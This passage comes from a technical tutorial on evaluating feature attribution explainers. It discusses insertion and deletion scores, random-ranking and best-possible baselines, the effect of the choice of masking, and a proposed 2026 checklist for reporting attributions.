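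The uniform control detects bad tie-breaking. In the running example, a uniform attribution gets the same scores as Explainer B, an ADD of 0.72 and an AUC of 1.00, when ties are broken in storage order. When ties are broken at random, both scores average 0.50.

It also helps to know the best possible score, which is rarely 1 for ADD or 0 for DEL. *AttributionLab* points this out for a model in which all the relevant pixels matter equally. If $m$ of $n$ features contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, restoring the output takes $m$ steps even with a perfect ranking, so the best ADD is $1 - m/(2n)$. For 10 such sensors out of 33, the best ADD is 0.85.

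For the running example, a full report would look like this:

| | AUC ($k=2$, $n=5$) | SUM | ADD | DEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Explainer B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Random ranking (average) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

A is as faithful as these tests can show, and B agrees better with the engineers. Averaging the four columns would hide that.

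Researchers disagree somewhat about whether testers need several replacement values. Elisha and colleagues found the same trends with black pixels, blur and noise. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* recommends choosing one kind of masking at the start, because scores with different masks correlate at 0.5 to 0.9. But those correlations are across images, for one explainer at a time. They show that images that score high under one mask tend to score high under another, which doesn't guarantee that the explainers stay in the same order.

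On wafer maps, the order did change with the replacement. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested four networks, each with an explainer suited to its design. With zeros as the replacement, a vision transformer with Attention Rollout had a deletion area of 0.211, while the other three, with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525. Blurring reversed the order. The networks differed as well as the explainers, a problem that a comparison on a single network would have avoided. Jia and colleagues therefore also ran RISE on all four networks, and the deletion area fell to about 0.1 for each, which suggests that the gap under zeros came mainly from the explainers.

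### The 2026 reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using additive attributions should report. They present the list as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It covers much of the procedure above, but its purpose is to make a single attribution reproducible, so a comparison of explainers needs more detail:

| Checklist item | What a comparison should add |
|---|---|
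| Model and output explained | the output that the test tracks |
| Feature grouping, signs and display | the tie rule |
| Explainer's baseline | the test's own replacement values |
| Random seeds and uncertainty | an interval for the paired difference |
| At least one faithfulness score | both ADD and DEL, the step size and a random ranking |
| No item for the known cause | $k$, $n$ and who marked the features |

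The checklist also covers things that the four scores leave out, including a stability score, the explainer's known failure modes and a sanity check. The usual sanity check randomises the model's weights, as in the test of Ra-NEM. Its result depends on how one measures the change in the attributions. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP's maps before and after full randomisation of one network have a correlation of 0.08 in their pixel rankings but 0.87 in their edges. The edges stay similar because the superpixels come from the picture, not the model.

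When explainers disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that the explainers explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and measuring their approximation errors. They count only the disagreement that remains as substantive. One of their sample reports gives an insertion area of 0.74 for IG on photographs but omits the test's replacement value and the score of a random ranking, even though 0.74 would be far worse than chance on the leaf photographs.
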